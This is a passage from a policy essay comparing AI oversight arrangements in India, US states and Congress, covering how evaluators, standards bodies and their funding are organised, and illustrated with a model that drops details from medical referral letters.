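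Neither document has a formal connection to AISI. If AISI found that a model often drops the last lines of long texts, it could publish the finding, but a hospital would have to know which model its supplier uses and work out what the finding means for referral letters. The MHRA could close this gap cheaply by keeping a register of the models used in health products and sending relevant findings to the hospitals concerned.

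### India's hub and partner institutions

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute works as a hub with universities and other research institutions as partners, rather than housing all its experts in one place. The government's AI governance guidelines, published that November, rely mainly on existing laws and sector regulators, such as the central bank for lending. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents.

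A network is a sensible choice for India, whose constitution recognises 22 languages. No central team could judge answers well in all of them, and Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, was one of the languages in which the AI judge was least reliable in the institutes' multilingual tests. A partner university in Hyderabad could write prompts in Telugu and score the answers, while the hub made sure results were comparable across languages.

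The partners' early projects mostly build tools. One, at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur, deals with bias in healthcare AI. A tool that detects bias is useful only if a hospital runs it and somebody acts on the result, and a university has no authority to require either. Being near a hospital also doesn't give researchers access to its letters or staff.

India therefore lacks a link between the partner institutions and the sector regulators. A state health department could, for instance, give a partner university access to a sample of records from ten hospitals and agree in advance on the error rate at which the department would restrict an AI tool. Without such an agreement, excellent research may identify local problems that nobody has the power to fix.

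### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models directly. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

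Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find that a company has not followed its published framework. But when each company writes its own, two companies can both pass while promising quite different levels of safety, though outsiders can at least see the difference by comparing the published frameworks.

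The definitions in these laws leave out most local harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Critical incidents include cases where such a risk is realised and injuries that follow from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. The case of the man whose summary omitted the numbness in his legs would not count. If the same omission harmed one patient at each of 60 hospitals, those cases probably wouldn't count either, because each would be a separate incident.

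California also requires a developer to state which languages a new frontier model supports. This could have helped the bilingual hospital, but a developer can call a language supported whether the model makes 2 omissions per hundred letters or 12. Requiring an error rate for each language would add little work for a developer once it has run the tests.

States regulate particular uses of AI under other laws. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 but still lets therapists use AI for administrative work. In California, a qualified professional must make any decision by a health insurer to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, even if the insurer uses AI. Officials who enforce such laws may learn a lot about how models fail, but the frontier laws give them no routine way to get their findings into a developer's safety framework.

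### The three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ in how far the regulator could go before anything went wrong:

| Bill | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
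| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harm |

The power to block a model would fill the largest gap in the state laws. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, also gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with evaluators, since they can't sell the model until the evaluators finish. But the regulator has to decide before anyone has seen the model in ordinary use. If it could only approve or refuse, it would have to weigh a small risk at many hospitals against benefits it can't yet measure. A better option would be to approve the model with conditions, such as a limit on the languages for which a developer may advertise medical summaries.

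The draft SAFE AI Act would instead address use by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could then have to pay for an injury far from its laboratory, which might make it more interested in local failures. Liability may not help with the referral tool, though, because the model did what the hospital asked, only badly, and the hospital chose to rely on it. A case also reaches court only after someone notices the harm and can afford to sue.

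The bills focus on dangerous models and leave oversight of ordinary uses mostly to existing agencies. The FDA, for example, would still decide whether a tool is a medical device. A short addition to the bills could require the new regulator to send its findings on a model to the federal agencies whose sectors use it, and require those agencies to report serious failures back.

### Separate budgets for standards, equipment and evaluations

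An oversight system has to pay for three kinds of work: writing standards, building equipment such as AISI's cyber ranges, and evaluating particular models or products. If one budget covers all three, the money tends to go to the most urgent work. Evaluating a new model is usually more urgent than writing a standard for medical summaries in a second language, because the model has a release date and the standard can be postponed.

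Suppose a body has ten experts, who together provide 120 months of work a year, and each evaluation takes two months of work. Evaluating 20 releases a year would take a third of their time. If releases tripled to 60, evaluations would take all of it, leaving nobody to improve the standard, and the test would become less useful.

Separate funding also avoids a conflict of interest. A body that charges for evaluations gains by writing a complicated standard that only its own staff can apply. The American product-safety organisation UL now keeps its standards work in a non-profit and its testing business in a company. European law similarly bars the national bodies that accredit testing laboratories from competing with them.

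Equipment needs separate funding because it can cost far more to build than to use, as with AISI's hardest range. If public money pays for a range that any qualified evaluator may use, a small university team can test a model. Otherwise, evaluators have to build their own, and only governments, rich donors and the AI companies can afford independent evaluations.

But complete separation would do harm, because the people who run a test are often the first to see what is wrong with it. AISI, for example, learned about the setup error in its range from its own evaluation. It would be sensible to protect each budget but have evaluators spend some weeks each year with the people who write the standards. Staff from hospitals and other deployers should join them, because these staff know which errors cause trouble in practice.

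### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that the AI industry would fund. Industry funding does not by itself make an overseer weak. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and fees from banks fund the OCC. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is a closer parallel. Brokerage firms fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules.

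Problems arise when regulators depend on fees from companies that can switch to another regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American lenders had this choice among federal regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision.

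An industry-funded AI body would therefore need a fee, set by law, that developers would have to pay even if they left. A public agency should approve the body's standards and be able to add its own. Otherwise, the companies that pay the most could insist on tests that their models already pass and that smaller competitors find expensive.

The funders' interests would also influence which standards the body writes. AI companies need common tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a disaster would damage them all. They have less reason to pay for a test of referral letters in a minority language. Hospitals, patients and police forces won't fund the body, so they would need guaranteed seats on the committees that choose what to test. Even with good standards, the body could not examine local use unless it also collected results from deployers.

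### Who the evaluators are, and who pays them

People disagree about evaluators partly because those who understand frontier models best have often worked at the companies that make them. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training large models can teach an evaluator where to look for faults, but an evaluator who learned this at a company may share its assumptions or hope to return to a better-paid job there.

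METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies largely on donations. Critics can object that donors who worry about AI catastrophes will fund evaluators who look for those risks, while bias in hiring or omissions in medical notes get less attention. That may be a fair criticism of which risks get studied, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong.

Choosing the evaluator and paying for the work are separate decisions, and existing arrangements combine them differently:

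| Arrangement | Chooses the evaluator | Pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outside assessment of a product in the EU | Developer | Developer | A lenient assessor may attract more customers |
| Outside assessment for a system under the AI Office | European Commission | Developer | Few systems qualify for it |
| METR's work at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, largely from donations | The company can withdraw access |
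| AISI's tests | Government, if the company agrees | Taxpayers | The company can refuse |
| Pollution audits in the Gujarat experiment | Regulator, by lot | Central fund | The regulator has to run the fund |

The PIP breast implant fraud shows what can go wrong with the first arrangement. PIP, a French company, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP had chosen and paid, had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV announced its visits, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced visits, but manufacturers still choose and pay them.

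The Omnibus goes further for systems under the AI Office. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body. The developer pays that body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work if it performs badly, so it has less reason to please the developer than assessors usually do. This arrangement will cover few systems, because most AI in regulated products stays under national authorities, and among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor.

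The same principle would improve the Illinois audits. The state could assign the auditors itself and still let developers pay, with fixed fees and repeat checks as in Gujarat. If developers choose their own auditors, the state should at least publish how often each auditor finds a serious fault, so that auditors who never find one are easy to spot.

### One set of rules or several?

The case for national rules is strongest for the model itself. Developers usually sell the same model in every state, and its ability to help with a cyberattack does not vary by state. If fifty states each ran a cyber range, they would mostly be testing for the same thing. The states might also set conflicting conditions, which a small developer would find harder to meet than Google would.

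Opponents of state AI laws have used this argument to urge Congress to override them. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1, because there was no federal law to replace the state rules. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The three current bills would instead leave stronger state laws in force.

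Some differences between state laws cost companies little. A company that has to report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can write one report within 72 hours and send it to both states. Different definitions of an incident cost more, because lawyers must examine each event twice. They also prevent researchers from simply adding up the reports. Different tests would cost the most. It therefore makes sense to standardise tests and definitions first and worry less about deadlines and fines.

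Variation between states is easier to justify in rules for particular uses of AI. American states license doctors and therapists, run many hospitals and prisons, and already have officials who inspect them. If one state bans AI therapy and another allows it under supervision, they can learn which policy works better, provided that both record what happens to patients. Rules can also reasonably differ between sectors. A health regulator should demand more evidence before use than a banking regulator, because a bank can often reverse a wrong loan decision, but nobody can undo nerve damage after a missed referral.

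States can also act sooner than Congress and try rules that it might later copy. California began by requiring developers to publish frameworks, and Illinois has added audits. If incident reports from both states use the same definitions, researchers may be able to see after 2028 whether developers follow their frameworks more closely once an auditor checks. The comparison will be imperfect because the largest developers have to obey both laws and may improve everywhere because of the Illinois audits. Rules for hospitals would be easier to compare, since a hospital in Chicago doesn't have to follow California's.
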